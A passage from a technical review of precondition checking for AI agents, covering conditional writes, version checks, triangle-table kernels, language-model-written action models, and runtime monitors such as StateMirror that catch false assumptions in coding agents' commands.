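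But this is close to a literal comparison of states. Although the program ignores some cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, a refreshed advertisement can still stop the agent. The test also counted stale actions rather than completed tasks, so an agent that stopped and alerted the user was scored as a success.

If the model has to look again, its new answer may also be out of date. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, Chen and Wang's agent hit it every time with its original click. When they restarted the model after each detected movement, the agent missed every time, because the restart added several seconds. A small program that only updated the position of the pending click took about 1.2 milliseconds and succeeded in every trial, even at higher speeds. Such a program works only if it updates the right thing. In another task, a trading signal reversed, and a new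 position was no use because the agent needed a different action.

A check that runs just before the action still leaves a gap in which the data can change. Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of tool calls into single tools, which cut the time between the calls from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds. To close the gap completely, the system that holds the data has to prevent changes during it or reject actions based on old data.

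### Locks, version numbers and conditional writes

A lock stops others from changing something until the agent has finished with it. Databases usually hold locks briefly, but an agent may hold one for seconds while it thinks or hours while it waits for approval. Meanwhile, everyone else has to wait or give up. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) compares locking with checking at the end when several agents work together. When one agent edited a document and another reviewed it, both methods discarded the reviewer's work in every session.

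Version numbers let all agents proceed and detect conflicts later. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system for teams of coding agents in which every file has a counter that goes up with each edit. When an agent writes to a file, it has to state which version it read. If the file has changed since then, STORM rejects the edit, shows the agent what changed and briefly reserves the file so that the agent can try again.

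The system can only compare versions for reads it has detected. According to *CoAgent* (2026), one system that reconstructed agents' reads from their web traffic missed 74% of the reads in a set of software repairs.

A changed version also doesn't mean the action is wrong. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, give the example of an agent waiting for approval to refund £80 under a limit of £100. The refund is still allowed if the customer's display name changes or the limit falls to £90, but the agent must stop if the limit falls to £50 or a colleague has already paid the refund.

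Their program, ATR, links each fact the agent read to the decision it supported and the action that followed. When a fact changes, ATR follows these links and rechecks only the conditions that depend on it, much as Pike monitors the conditions that later steps need. A check took about 11 microseconds. ATR gave the right response in all 210,000 runs, but these runs repeated only 15 cases, involved no language model, and used conditions and correct answers that developers had written.

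The safest way to check a precondition is to make it part of the write. For example, a database can use a conditional write to promote a data file only if it has passed validation. The database checks the condition and makes the change as one atomic operation, so nothing can change between the two steps. Common web and cloud services support conditional updates, often based on a version number. Jiang and colleagues note that browsers have no equivalent for a click, and suggest one that would submit an action together with its precondition.

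Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these methods on 16 operations in a real database, such as deleting files and granting access. When a trial included a change, they made the change at the worst possible moment, either just before the write or between a separate check and the write. Half of the changes made the action unsafe, and the rest were harmless.

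| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Median time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Write only if nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 0.13 |
| Write only if the record's version is unchanged | 0% | 80% | 0.10 |
| Write only if the action's conditions hold | 0% | 0% | 0.19 |
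| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 0.52 |

The separate check looks useless here only because every change fell in the gap. When changes came at random times, it allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with up to 66% without a check.

The version number must come from the software that served the read. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number the model wrote in its request, some unsafe writes got through. In 44% of its requests, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the number it gave happened to match the new version.

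A conditional write protects only against the problems its conditions cover. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions did not mention, such as an expired approval, and the conditional write stopped none of them. The version check stopped three, because those hazards changed the record. The other two involved changes elsewhere, such as a new reference to a file that the agent was about to delete. Adding a condition that checked for references still failed when someone was inserting one at the same moment. The deletion became safe only when both operations had to lock the file's record first.

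### Cheap checks before irreversible actions

Boutilier suggests saving effort by concentrating checks on critical points, after which abandoning the plan would lead to a very bad outcome. Deleting a database without a backup is an extreme case, because no later plan can repair the damage. This makes v(π_fail) in his formula very low, so even a small chance of failure justifies a check.

Suppose a check costs a hundredth of a cent and a wrong deletion costs $10,000. If catching the error avoids the whole loss, the check is worth making when the chance that the deletion is wrong is above one in 100 million. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely, so the agent should check every time.

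If 1% of safe deletions trigger a false alarm, and each alarm takes $5 of someone's time, false alarms cost an average of about 5 cents per deletion, 500 times the cost of running the check. The check is still worth making if more than about one deletion in 200,000 would be wrong. But people may start to approve deletions without reading the alarms, which is a good reason to test the action's conditions instead of stopping whenever a version number changes.

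If someone makes a harmful change to the record once an hour on average, a 6.5-second gap between the check and the deletion has about a 0.18% chance of containing one, so the expected loss is $18 per deletion. Shortening the gap to 0.13 seconds reduces the loss to about 36 cents, which is still far more than a conditional write costs. An early check can save wasted work, but it can't replace a check at the moment of deletion.

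Some conditions depend on data outside the database, such as a refund limit stored in another system. Lyu and colleagues changed such a limit after the check in 100 runs, and a conditional write that tested only the order's version let every refund through. When the write also tested the limit's version, it rejected all 100. If the system can't include such a test, they recommend blocking irreversible actions by default. A check by a second language model doesn't solve this problem, and it can take seconds instead of milliseconds, so the delay and the risk of an outdated answer matter again.

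## Action models and plans written by language models

A conditional write works only if someone has stated the condition. To compute kernels for a language agent, a program needs more information, namely a sequence of steps, a goal it can test, and an action model for each step. A user's request rarely contains any of these in a form the program can use.

### Archiving a set of reports

Suppose a user asks an agent to archive the quarterly reports, which are in a folder called CURRENT, and to send the finance team a link. The agent plans to create a folder called ARCHIVE, move the reports into it, create a share link for the folder, and email the link. A person could write this action model for the four steps:

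| Action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. MAKE(ARCHIVE) | FREE(ARCHIVE): nothing has that name yet | EXISTS(ARCHIVE): there is a folder with that name | FREE(ARCHIVE) |
| 2. MOVE(REPORTS, CURRENT, ARCHIVE) | IN(REPORTS, CURRENT); EXISTS(ARCHIVE) | IN(REPORTS, ARCHIVE) | IN(REPORTS, CURRENT) |
| 3. SHARE(ARCHIVE) | EXISTS(ARCHIVE) | LINK(ARCHIVE): a working link opens the folder | |
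| 4. EMAIL(ARCHIVE, FINANCE) | LINK(ARCHIVE); ADDRESS(FINANCE): the agent has the team's address | SENT(ARCHIVE, FINANCE) | |

The goal is that the reports are in ARCHIVE, the link works, and the finance team has been sent it. As in the robot's triangle table, each row shows what a step needs and each column shows where it comes from:

| | Column 0: true at the start | Column 1: added by MAKE | Column 2: added by MOVE | Column 3: added by SHARE | Column 4: added by EMAIL |
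|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1:** MAKE | FREE(ARCHIVE) | | | | |
| **Row 2:** MOVE | IN(REPORTS, CURRENT) | EXISTS(ARCHIVE) | | | |
| **Row 3:** SHARE | | EXISTS(ARCHIVE) | | | |
| **Row 4:** EMAIL | ADDRESS(FINANCE) | | | LINK(ARCHIVE) | |
| **Row 5:** goal | | | IN(REPORTS, ARCHIVE) | LINK(ARCHIVE) | SENT(ARCHIVE, FINANCE) |

Four actions give five kernels. The last one, K₅, is the goal. EMAIL supplies SENT, so K₄ keeps the rest of the goal and adds the address that EMAIL needs. SHARE supplies the link, so K₃ replaces the link with the folder's existence. The same procedure gives K₂ and K₁:

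| Kernel | Conditions | Response if this is the highest true kernel |
|---|---|---|
| K₅ | IN(REPORTS, ARCHIVE); LINK(ARCHIVE); SENT(ARCHIVE, FINANCE) | Stop |
| K₄ | IN(REPORTS, ARCHIVE); LINK(ARCHIVE); ADDRESS(FINANCE) | Email the link |
| K₃ | IN(REPORTS, ARCHIVE); EXISTS(ARCHIVE); ADDRESS(FINANCE) | Create the link |
| K₂ | IN(REPORTS, CURRENT); EXISTS(ARCHIVE); ADDRESS(FINANCE) | Move the reports |
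| K₁ | IN(REPORTS, CURRENT); FREE(ARCHIVE); ADDRESS(FINANCE) | Create the folder |

Suppose someone created the ARCHIVE folder last year. K₁ is false because the name is taken, and a monitor that tested only the first action's precondition would stop there. K₃, K₄ and K₅ are false because the reports are still in CURRENT. K₂ is true, so the agent skips creating the folder and moves the reports. If ARCHIVE is instead an ordinary file, the name is taken but there is no folder, so no kernel is true and the agent has to replan, perhaps with a different name. The table has no entry for an existing folder's other contents, although the link would expose them to the finance team.

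If the agent runs the command to create the folder but no folder appears, K₂ and K₃ are false because there is no folder, and K₄ and K₅ are false because there is no link. K₁ is still true, so the agent tries again, up to a set number of attempts. The monitor has to check for the folder after each attempt, because assuming that MAKE had worked would repeat Gupta's accident.

The model treats the reports as a single object. If the move stopped halfway, neither folder would contain all the reports, and no kernel would be true. Giving each file its own statement and move would let the agent resume, but would make the table longer.

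### Letting a language model write the action model

A person can write four descriptions by hand, but an agent may have hundreds of tools. A language model could write the descriptions instead, but its errors would affect the kernels.

If the description of EMAIL omits the address, kernels K₁ to K₄ no longer include that condition. The agent then moves the reports and creates the link before discovering that it has no address to send the link to. An unnecessary precondition makes a kernel false when the plan would have worked. Some omissions are harmless, such as leaving the folder out of the description of MOVE, because SHARE needs the folder later and K₂ still includes it. If the descriptions of MOVE and SHARE both omit the folder, K₂ is true even after the folder's creation has failed, and the monitor allows the move.

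Early work relied on people to catch such errors. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan (2023) had GPT-4 write PDDL descriptions of more than 40 actions. After people and validation programs had corrected these, ordinary planners used them to solve 48 tasks. This way, people correct the model once instead of checking every plan. *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators* (2024) shows that such corrections are hard to automate by comparing texts, because a generated action can share most of its statements with the correct version but behave differently, or look quite different but be equivalent.

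*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models on 101 planning domains. The models received a description of each action in ordinary language, without its preconditions and effects, and had to infer them. The paper scored the results with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the correct preconditions and adds few wrong ones. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 57.6 out of 100 for preconditions, and 65.0 after up to three rounds of syntax correction.

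Files with invalid syntax appear to have scored zero. If so, the score among valid files was about 80 before the corrections and 73 after them. Correcting the syntax made more files usable but did not make their preconditions more accurate. The researchers examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors by hand and found that most were omitted preconditions or effects. They also asked a language model to find the errors, but its judgements barely agreed with those of human annotators.

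Later systems test the action model by using it. In *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), one agent searches the web for missing background, another writes the model, and two more check it by writing small test programs and trying out tasks. With GPT-4.1-mini, this raised the precondition score on the same benchmark from 49.3 to 63.7. Much of the gain came from fewer syntax errors, which raised the share of usable files from 78% to 93%.

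*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on ten standard planning domains. The system first extracts relations such as "robot at room" from the description and looks up the words' meanings in dictionaries. It then checks each action separately, gives the whole domain model to two planners, and revises it if neither finds a plan. With DeepSeek-v4-flash and GPT-5-mini, the generated domain models contained 98% and 99% of the correct preconditions and 97% of the correct effects. Planners using them solved 95% and 93% of the test problems, compared with 53% and 71% for domain models written in a single attempt. In Barman, the hardest domain, with 109 preconditions and effects, they solved only 47% and 33%.

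These figures are limited evidence that the generated preconditions would work for monitoring. The 98% and 99% are the shares of correct preconditions that the system found, and they don't account for the wrong ones it added. The problem-solving rate counts a success whenever a planner finds a plan under the generated model, and a missing precondition usually makes that easier. If MOVE and SHARE did not require a folder, a planner could omit MAKE, and the shorter plan would still count as a success. The system's final check has the same weakness, because the system stops revising as soon as either planner finds a plan. The descriptions also came from correct PDDL files, and the system received each action's name and the types of its inputs. The documentation of a real tool may be much less complete.

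### Action models for an agent's own tools

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, come closer to the archive example. They had language models infer the preconditions and effects of 100 artificial tools for calendars, email, files and similar work. The average scores depended on what information the models received:

| Information | Precondition score | Effect score |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 77 | 86 |
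| Name and description | 72 | 86 |
| The above, with the input and output schema | 99 | 80 |
| All of the above, with short documentation | 100 | 77 |

The schema probably helps so much because many preconditions are the inputs a tool needs, such as an event identifier for a calendar update. It helps less with effects. Several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event. Records of tool use showed this because they contained the state before and after each call. With both documentation and records, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100 for preconditions and 98 for effects.

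Babu and Iyer then used these descriptions to decide which tool to offer an agent at each step of 102 tasks. Agents completed 98% of the tasks, compared with 99% when people had written the descriptions and 78% when the agents saw all 100 tools. However, the researchers supplied the vocabulary of possible conditions in advance and simulated the tools. Most of the records also came from successful runs, which are poor evidence of preconditions. For example, if the destination folder existed in every recorded move, we can't tell from the records whether a move would fail without it.

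Some rules need much less than a full action model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) assigns each tool one of four types of effect, along with a flag and a pattern for the data it affects. The types support general rules, such as asking for confirmation before an irreversible action, reading current data before changing it, and never repeating an action that creates, sends or pays. In the archive example, if the agent sends the email but the monitor can't confirm it, K₄ remains the highest true kernel and the monitor sends the email again. If EMAIL were labeled as an action that sends something, the last rule would prevent this.

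Other systems revise the action model after a run, which PLANEX's designers could not automate. *PSALM-V* (2025) gives a language model the current guess at an action's preconditions and effects, together with an example run, and asks it to add what is missing and correct what is wrong. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) asks the model to write new PDDL files that start from the failed step. If the available information isn't enough to solve the problem, the model must propose a smaller goal or state what is missing. In the archive example, either prompt might lead a model to discover that MOVE needs a folder, but only after the agent has noticed a failure.

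### Plans

Producing the sequence of steps is easier for current models, provided they have an action model. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models PDDL files for 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked every plan with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some valid plans had more than 200 steps.

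To test whether the models relied on familiar words, the researchers replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. It recognised the underlying puzzle in four of the eight domains, but in the other four it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the original names. Conventional planners still need far less computation, often solving a task within seconds on a single processor core.

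Plans for less formal tasks contain many more errors. *SIMMER* (2026) had six models write plans for 100 cooking tasks and ran them in a simulated kitchen. On average, 7% of plans were free of errors. Depending on the model, 29% to 52% of plans contained a silent failure, which raised no error but spoiled the result or made it unsafe, and 20% to 45% contained at least one irreversible failure. In *DisasterBench* (2026), where models plan sequences of tool calls for disaster response, GPT-5.4 matched the reference plan exactly in 54% to 66% of cases, depending on the planning method. Exact matching is a strict test because a different plan may also work.

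A program should therefore run temporal projection on a plan before building a triangle table from it, which again requires an action model.

### Judging whether an action is possible

An agent could skip the written action model and ask a language model whether the next action's preconditions hold. Researchers have tested how well language models answer this question in several forms, and the results depend heavily on the form.

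*ACPBench* (2024) asks yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, such as whether a given action is possible in a given state. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) instead asks for a list of every possible action, and gives credit only if the list is complete and contains nothing else. The best model tested, o1-preview, answered 44% of questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 25%. Partial credit would raise o1-preview's score to 57%. Including the PDDL files in the prompt raised DeepSeek V3's score from 21% to 32%.

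These models are now old, and the researchers limited most answers to 1,000 tokens, which may have cut some short. More recently, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the question formats using models with publicly available weights. Average accuracy was 15.5% for listing all the possible actions and about 82% for yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. The averages include some very small models. When Qwen3.5-27B reasoned before answering, it listed all the possible actions correctly in 39% of cases.

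A monitor only has to judge one proposed action or find the first step in a plan that will fail, so it doesn't need the full list. Qwen3.5-27B found that step correctly in 93% of cases. Huang and colleagues did not test the strongest proprietary models, which probably do better. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, several models wrote valid plans of 200 steps, which required choosing a possible action at every step.

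A language model is an odd choice for checking preconditions when someone has already written the action model and the state. An ordinary program can test whether every precondition is in the list of true statements, and it will always give the right answer for that list. Language models are more useful for producing the list and the action descriptions, but they also make mistakes in doing so. Huang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B to write a program that represented each problem and worked out the answer. The program explored the problem correctly for only 325 of 1,040 questions, but its final answer was right for all 325. Most of the failures they examined came from errors in representing the problem or exploring its states.

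### Robots that report the failed precondition

Robot planners based on language models often have a ready-made action model, because engineers write a fixed set of skills and can attach preconditions to each one. In *CAPE* (2022), a language model proposes a sequence of skills. If the robot can't carry out a skill because a precondition is false, the program includes that precondition in a prompt asking the model for a corrective action.

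In the archive example, the prompt would include the message that the agent cannot move the reports because the folder does not exist. The natural correction is to create the folder, after which the agent could retry the move. If the message were only that the move had failed, the agent might just try it again. SIPE chose from prewritten types of repair, whereas a language model can suggest any skill the robot has.

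How much feedback helps depends on how the system uses it. Liu and colleagues tested a simple version in which the language model rewrote its action model after planners reported an error. This raised the share of problems solved from 53% to 66% with DeepSeek-v4-flash and from 71% to 77% with GPT-5-mini. Their full system, which also checked each action and analysed the planners' reports, reached 95% and 93% respectively. The tests used planning problems rather than physical robots.

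For robots, the main difficulty may be finding the information they need. *RoboQuest* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on tasks where a robot has to search for and inspect objects. The models carried out the physical skills reliably when they were given the hidden information, but failed in most episodes without it. In 38% to 41% of the failures, the robot had never looked for the evidence it needed, and a further 25% to 34% came from wrong decisions. Precondition feedback helps only once the robot has found out that a condition is false. If the robot never opens the cupboard that contains the missing object, the program cannot report a violation.

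### Agents without a fixed plan

When an agent chooses one action at a time, a monitor has no sequence of actions from which to build a table. An agent may also declare a plan and then not follow it.

A monitor can still check the preconditions of each proposed action. This requires an action model and the current state, but no plan. In the archive example, it would catch the missing folder before the first file moved. It would handle two other events less well than a monitor with kernels:

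| Event | Checking only the next action | Using kernels |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no address for the finance team | The agent creates the folder, moves the reports and creates the link, then stops at the email | No kernel is true at the start, so the agent replans before it changes anything |
| A colleague moves the reports back to CURRENT after the agent creates the link | The email is possible, so the agent sends a link to an empty folder | K₂ is the highest true kernel, so the agent moves the reports again and then sends the link |

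In the first case, the single-step check gives no early warning. In the second, every precondition for sending the email holds, but sending it no longer achieves the goal.

Some of this protection is possible without a plan. K₅ depends only on the goal, so a program can test it before the agent reports that the task is complete. That would reveal the empty folder, but only after the team had received the email. A program could also watch for landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. If the goal is for the finance team to receive a working link, the link has to exist first. If a landmark can no longer become true, the agent should stop early. But someone has to identify the landmarks, and Qwen3.5-27B named one correctly in only 54% of Huang and colleagues' questions. A program with an action model can find some landmarks automatically.

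Another option is to let the plan change but require the agent to declare each change. Oota and colleagues score how closely an agent follows its plan, using the latest version if the agent has explicitly revised the remaining steps. A monitor could recompute its kernels whenever the agent declares a revision. This takes little computation for a four-step plan, but if the agent changed the plan without declaring it, the monitor would check the wrong conditions.

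Coarser plans are easier to follow. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) presents LivePlan, which checks a coding agent against the phases of a plan. It intervenes if the agent spends seven consecutive steps in the same phase or drifts away from the plan. The researchers chose seven based on earlier runs without intervention, in which the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.6 when it failed. LivePlan can block an action, but only five times in a row, so a false alarm can't stop the agent indefinitely. This kind of monitor can detect that an agent is stuck, but not which precondition is missing.

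Some agents do commit to a plan. *CamAgent* (2026), a system for analysing photographs from wildlife cameras, has a language model write an ordered list of tool calls before any of them run. Each tool's description includes its preconditions, and a program checks these along with the arguments and the dependencies between calls. In one example, the agent planned eight calls to study when animals were active, and all eight succeeded. The program can reject a call but cannot change the plan. It makes these checks before the first call, so it would need to repeat them during execution to catch a condition that became false partway through.

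## Reading preconditions from a command or an edit

In CamAgent, each tool's description includes its preconditions. A coding agent with a command line can run any program, and nobody has written such descriptions for all of them. But the text of a command often reveals what it needs. For example, `python reproduce.py` can work only if the current folder contains a file called reproduce.py, and a program can check this by reading the command and looking in the folder.

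Shan and colleagues built StateMirror to do this for coding agents. It uses rules that the researchers wrote by hand to describe what shell commands, editing tools and Python code require. It needs no plan and makes no calls to a language model.

### From an action to its conditions

StateMirror intercepts each action just before the harness runs it, and then takes four steps:

1. **Normalise the action.** Agents may issue shell commands, structured tool calls or Python code. StateMirror converts them all into one kind of record, which includes the current folder, the arguments and any code. If the command runs a script, StateMirror also reads the script.
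2. **Extract predicates.** A predicate here is a statement about the workspace that a program can test, such as file_exists or symbol_defined. For Python code, StateMirror parses the text into a tree and looks for imports and file operations.
3. **Probe the workspace.** Read-only checks test each predicate against the files, installed packages and tool definitions as they are at that moment.
4. **Report what is false.** If a probe confirms that a predicate is false, the agent gets a warning that names it.

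Shan and colleagues give an example for each kind of condition:

| Action | Predicate | What the probe finds |
|---|---|---|
| `from dvc import DVC` | symbol_defined(dvc, DVC) | The package dvc exists but contains nothing called DVC |
| `python reproduce.py`, run in /repo | file_exists(/repo/reproduce.py) | The folder exists but the file does not |
| `pytest test_sqlparse.py::test_tokenize` | pytest_target_exists(test_sqlparse.py, test_tokenize) | The file exists but has no test with that name |
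| `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` | tool_path_arg_exists(100, file) | There is no file called 100 |

In the last example, the agent tried to search lines 100 to 1200, but the tool treats whatever follows the search term as a file name.

The predicates depend on both the operation and the path. Reading a file requires that the file exist, while creating one generally requires only that its parent folder exist.

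StateMirror recovers an action's preconditions but not its effects, so it can check the next action but cannot compute a kernel for the rest of a plan.

### How often agents assume something false

The 9,595 false assumptions that Shan and colleagues confirmed among 120,801 actions came from 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, on software repairs. At least one occurred in 47% of the failed runs and 32% of the successful ones. Almost all of them concerned a few kinds of fact:

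| What the agent was wrong about | Share |
|---|---|
| A file, a path or the current folder | 43.3% |
| A Python module, package or name | 41.9% |
| A tool's arguments or the state of the editor | 14.7% |
| The version of installed software | 0.04% |

To find out what happened after a false assumption, the researchers followed 1,606 episodes in which they could identify what the agent had been trying to use. In 70% of them, the agent got the intended command to work after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In the other 30%, it never got the command to work, continued for a median of 18 steps and failed the task. The false assumption may not have caused those failures, because about four-fifths of all runs in the sample failed.

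These runs, from a public collection by the cloud company Nebius, are also old. According to Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, open-weight models produced them in 2024, and the later runs came mostly from fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. A model trained on the collection solved only 19% of a sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

Newer models seem to make fewer such mistakes. Shan and colleagues ran StateMirror on 475 runs with the 2026 model Qwen3.8 and found a false assumption worth acting on in 79 of them (17%), compared with 44% of the older runs. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because people checked the older runs and StateMirror misses some cases that people would find. Still, the older study's figure of 8% of actions is probably too high for current agents.

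### Probes compared with model judges

For their main test, Shan and colleagues collected 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents: SWE-agent, OpenHands, Sonar and Honeycomb. They searched the logs for signs of failure and reconstructed the workspace as it was just before each action. Annotators judged that 1,401 of the actions had relied on a false assumption and the other 1,107 had not.

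In the results below, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of false assumptions that the method caught.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linter, which looks for errors within the code itself | 0.211 | 0.025 | 0.004 ms |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 0.694 | 0.535 | 17.7 s |
| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 0.640 | 0.542 | 14.5 s |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 0.771 | 0.445 | 16.8 s |
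| Extract predicates and assume they are all false | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.75 ms |
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 1.5 ms |

The linter did badly because most of these actions were well-formed code that referred to something that didn't exist. The judges were language models that received the action, a summary of earlier edits and some context about the repository, but they could not inspect the workspace, so the comparison mostly shows the value of inspecting it. A judge that could list files might have done much better, though it would still have taken seconds per action.

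Shan and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. StateMirror scored 0.817 and the best judge 0.604. But 56% of the actions in the test had a false assumption, so a program that flagged every action would score 0.717, which makes the judges a weak standard of comparison.

StateMirror raised a false alarm for 64 of the 1,107 acceptable actions, or 5.8%. At that rate, if 8% of an agent's actions relied on a false assumption, almost half of all alarms would be false. StateMirror did much better in live use. Over 3,829 actions on 385 repair tasks, it gave 50 warnings, and 46 of those actions failed immediately. One likely reason for the difference is that every action in the main test had shown some sign of trouble. Another is that the reconstructed workspaces lacked some temporary files created by earlier steps, so StateMirror reported files as missing when the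 agent had them.

To test whether the warnings also help, the researchers took the 79 Qwen3.8 runs with a detected problem, replayed each one up to the faulty action, and let the agent continue with StateMirror blocking such actions.

| Average per task | Warnings logged but not shown | Faulty actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's time | 739 s | 623 s |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 710,000 |
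| Tasks solved, out of 79 | 48 | 48 |

Blocking cut time by 16% and token use by 12%, but the agent did not solve any more tasks overall. This makes sense because most of these actions would have produced an error message that the agent could read, so the warning only gave it the same information sooner. Averaged over all 475 runs, the saving is about 19 seconds per run.

In one run on a bug in the web framework Django, the agent tried to run a script that imported a package it had never created. StateMirror blocked the command, and the agent wrote the missing definitions first. Ten steps later, the agent tried to run tests from a file that did not exist. After the warning, it looked through the test folder, found the project's real test program and went on to fix the bug.

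StateMirror lets some actions run despite a false predicate. A programmer or an agent may run a test to see which import fails, so StateMirror allows some test commands even when a dependency is missing. It stops these commands only if the test or the program that runs it is missing.

### The conditions it misses

StateMirror missed 390 of the 1,401 false assumptions. Shan and colleagues traced each miss to a stage of the process:

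| Where the miss arose | Misses |
|---|---|
| Extracting conditions from code | 106 |
| Extracting conditions from commands | 95 |
| Reconstructing a file that the action used | 87 |
| Identifying what kind of thing the action referred to | 51 |
| Following chains of imports or other indirect references | 38 |
| Probing the workspace | 13 |

Only 3% of the misses arose in the probing stage. In most of the others, StateMirror never produced the predicate it should have tested. A file name may be an argument to a library function that the extractor has no rule for, or one of a command's many options. The name may also be impossible to know before the code runs, for instance if the program builds it from the date.

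Following imports further did not help much. When StateMirror also checked the imported files' own imports, it caught 5 more false assumptions but raised 5 more false alarms. Another level brought the totals to 8 and 11. Large packages often import a module only under certain conditions or also offer it under an old name, so a missing import several levels down may be harmless.

StateMirror did worst on conditions of the environment, catching 1 of 13. Its rules cover some of these, such as whether a program is installed and recent enough, but it can check a version only when the command specifies which one it needs. Code that requires a recent version of Python rarely specifies this, and a command that starts a test suite may not mention the database the tests connect to. Thirteen cases are too few for a reliable rate. Such cases are also probably rarer in this test than in ordinary work,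 because software-repair benchmarks give the agent a computer with the right programs already installed.

Recall was lower on successful runs, at 0.532. Many of those misses involved objects that lacked some property when the program ran, or temporary files that were created and deleted during the run. A check based only on the text before execution can't detect either.

### Failures that raise no error

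Shan and colleagues collected cases by searching for errors, so their test provides little evidence about silent failures such as Gupta's accident. His assistant's command to move a file to a folder that did not exist would probably have passed StateMirror's rules. Nothing in the command showed that the destination was supposed to be a folder, and renaming a file requires only that the file exists and that there is a folder to hold the new name.

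An agent is much less likely to notice a problem that comes without an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into the tools that six models were using, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. They also reported problems in 27% of trials with no introduced fault, so some of the reports in that 59% were probably not responses to the fault. Adding a prompt instruction to check every result made no measurable difference.

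Preconditions are worth testing before an action because the agent may not notice if the action fails. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) sorts attempted actions into successes, clean failures and silent failures. In a clean failure, the action is refused or has no effect, and the agent finds out and can try again. Althoubi decides the correct result of each test action before running it, so silent failures can be counted directly without waiting for a symptom.

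### Shell commands

Althoubi assembled 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid examples from tldr, a volunteer-maintained collection of command-line examples. The rest were similar commands with a deliberate mistake, split equally among four types: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option such as `--colr`, and an invalid short option such as `-q`.

The verifier has the shell parse the command without running it, checks whether the program is installed, and compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. Once it has read a program's help text, these checks take about 2.5 milliseconds.

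| Checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, and syntax is valid | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, skipping ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The syntax and program checks raised no false alarms because they test the preconditions directly. For instance, the shell cannot run a command that it cannot parse. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, each because the verifier had failed to extract a real option from the help text. For example, the search program grep accepts the British spelling `--colour`, which the extracted list may not contain.

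The exact checks caught half of the errors because Althoubi built the test so that half of the errors were of the two kinds they detect. Althoubi also used the same two checks to confirm that those commands were invalid, so the verifier was bound to catch all of them. Real agents may make these mistakes in very different proportions. In StateMirror's test, the rules about missing programs, tests and software versions together caught only one case that the other rules missed. Althoubi tried the verifier on only 42 commands from a real model, a version of Claude, and all 42 were valid.

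The false alarms are more informative, since the valid commands came from people. An agent that issued 50 valid commands like these would trigger about five false alarms with the full set of checks. Althoubi therefore recommends blocking a command only if it fails an exact check and giving a warning for an unfamiliar option. Even the exact checks can raise false alarms, because the program lookup misses shortcuts that a user has defined and the syntax check rejects a command that the agent is sending in several parts.

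### Line numbers and quoted text

An agent that edits a file has to identify the part it wants to change. Take a file with three lines:

| Line | Text when the agent reads it | Text when the edit arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | total = 0 | # prices in pounds |
| 2 | limit = 100 | total = 0 |
| 3 | tax = 5 | limit = 100 |
| 4 | | tax = 5 |

The agent is about to raise the limit to 200, but someone has since added a comment at the top, which moved every line down. If the edit is "replace line 2 with limit = 200", it overwrites the total and leaves the old limit in place, and the editing tool reports success. If the edit is "replace limit = 100 with limit = 200", the tool finds the text on its new line and changes the limit correctly. If someone had instead changed the limit to 150, the tool would find no match for this second edit and return an error.

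Both edits have the same precondition: the text to be replaced is still what the agent saw. The quoted edit includes that text, so the editing tool can test the precondition when it writes, much like a conditional write in a database. The numbered edit omits the text, so no checker can recover it from the command.

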